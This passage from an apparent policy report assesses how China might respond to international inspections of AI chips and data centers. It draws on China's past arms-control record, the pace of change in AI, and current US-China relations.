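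China is also much stronger than when it made its largest concessions. When it ratified the chemical convention in 1997, its economy was about a ninth the size of the American one at market exchange rates. It is now nearly two thirds the size. *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, Mokry's brief for the Toda Peace Institute, finds that Beijing describes arms control in much the same way in all three white papers, despite major changes in its military power. Its conduct has changed more. It stopped reporting its civilian plutonium after 2017 and has since turned against pressure on Iran. In 2022 it twice gave American inspectors more access, both times when its companies were about to lose business. The older cases therefore probably make China look more willing to accept inspection than it is now, so this report gives no prediction of new access more than medium confidence.

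Another problem is that AI may change faster than inspections can be set up. More than four years passed between China's signature of the chemical convention and the first inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put each cycle of change in AI at 6 to 24 months, so AI could go through two to eight cycles in the same period. Political relations can change even faster. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen amid new American chip restrictions and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

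Some of the predictions would hold for any great power. The United States has also not ratified the test ban and has kept national security exceptions to nuclear and chemical inspections. It would surely keep Chinese inspectors out of its military computing, whatever China did. China's record is most useful where the two countries have differed, for example over how much weight intelligence should carry in an accusation and whether to publish warhead totals. Those differences make it easier to predict that Beijing would resist American-run location checks and a full count of its chips than to predict how it would respond to inspections of commercial data centers.
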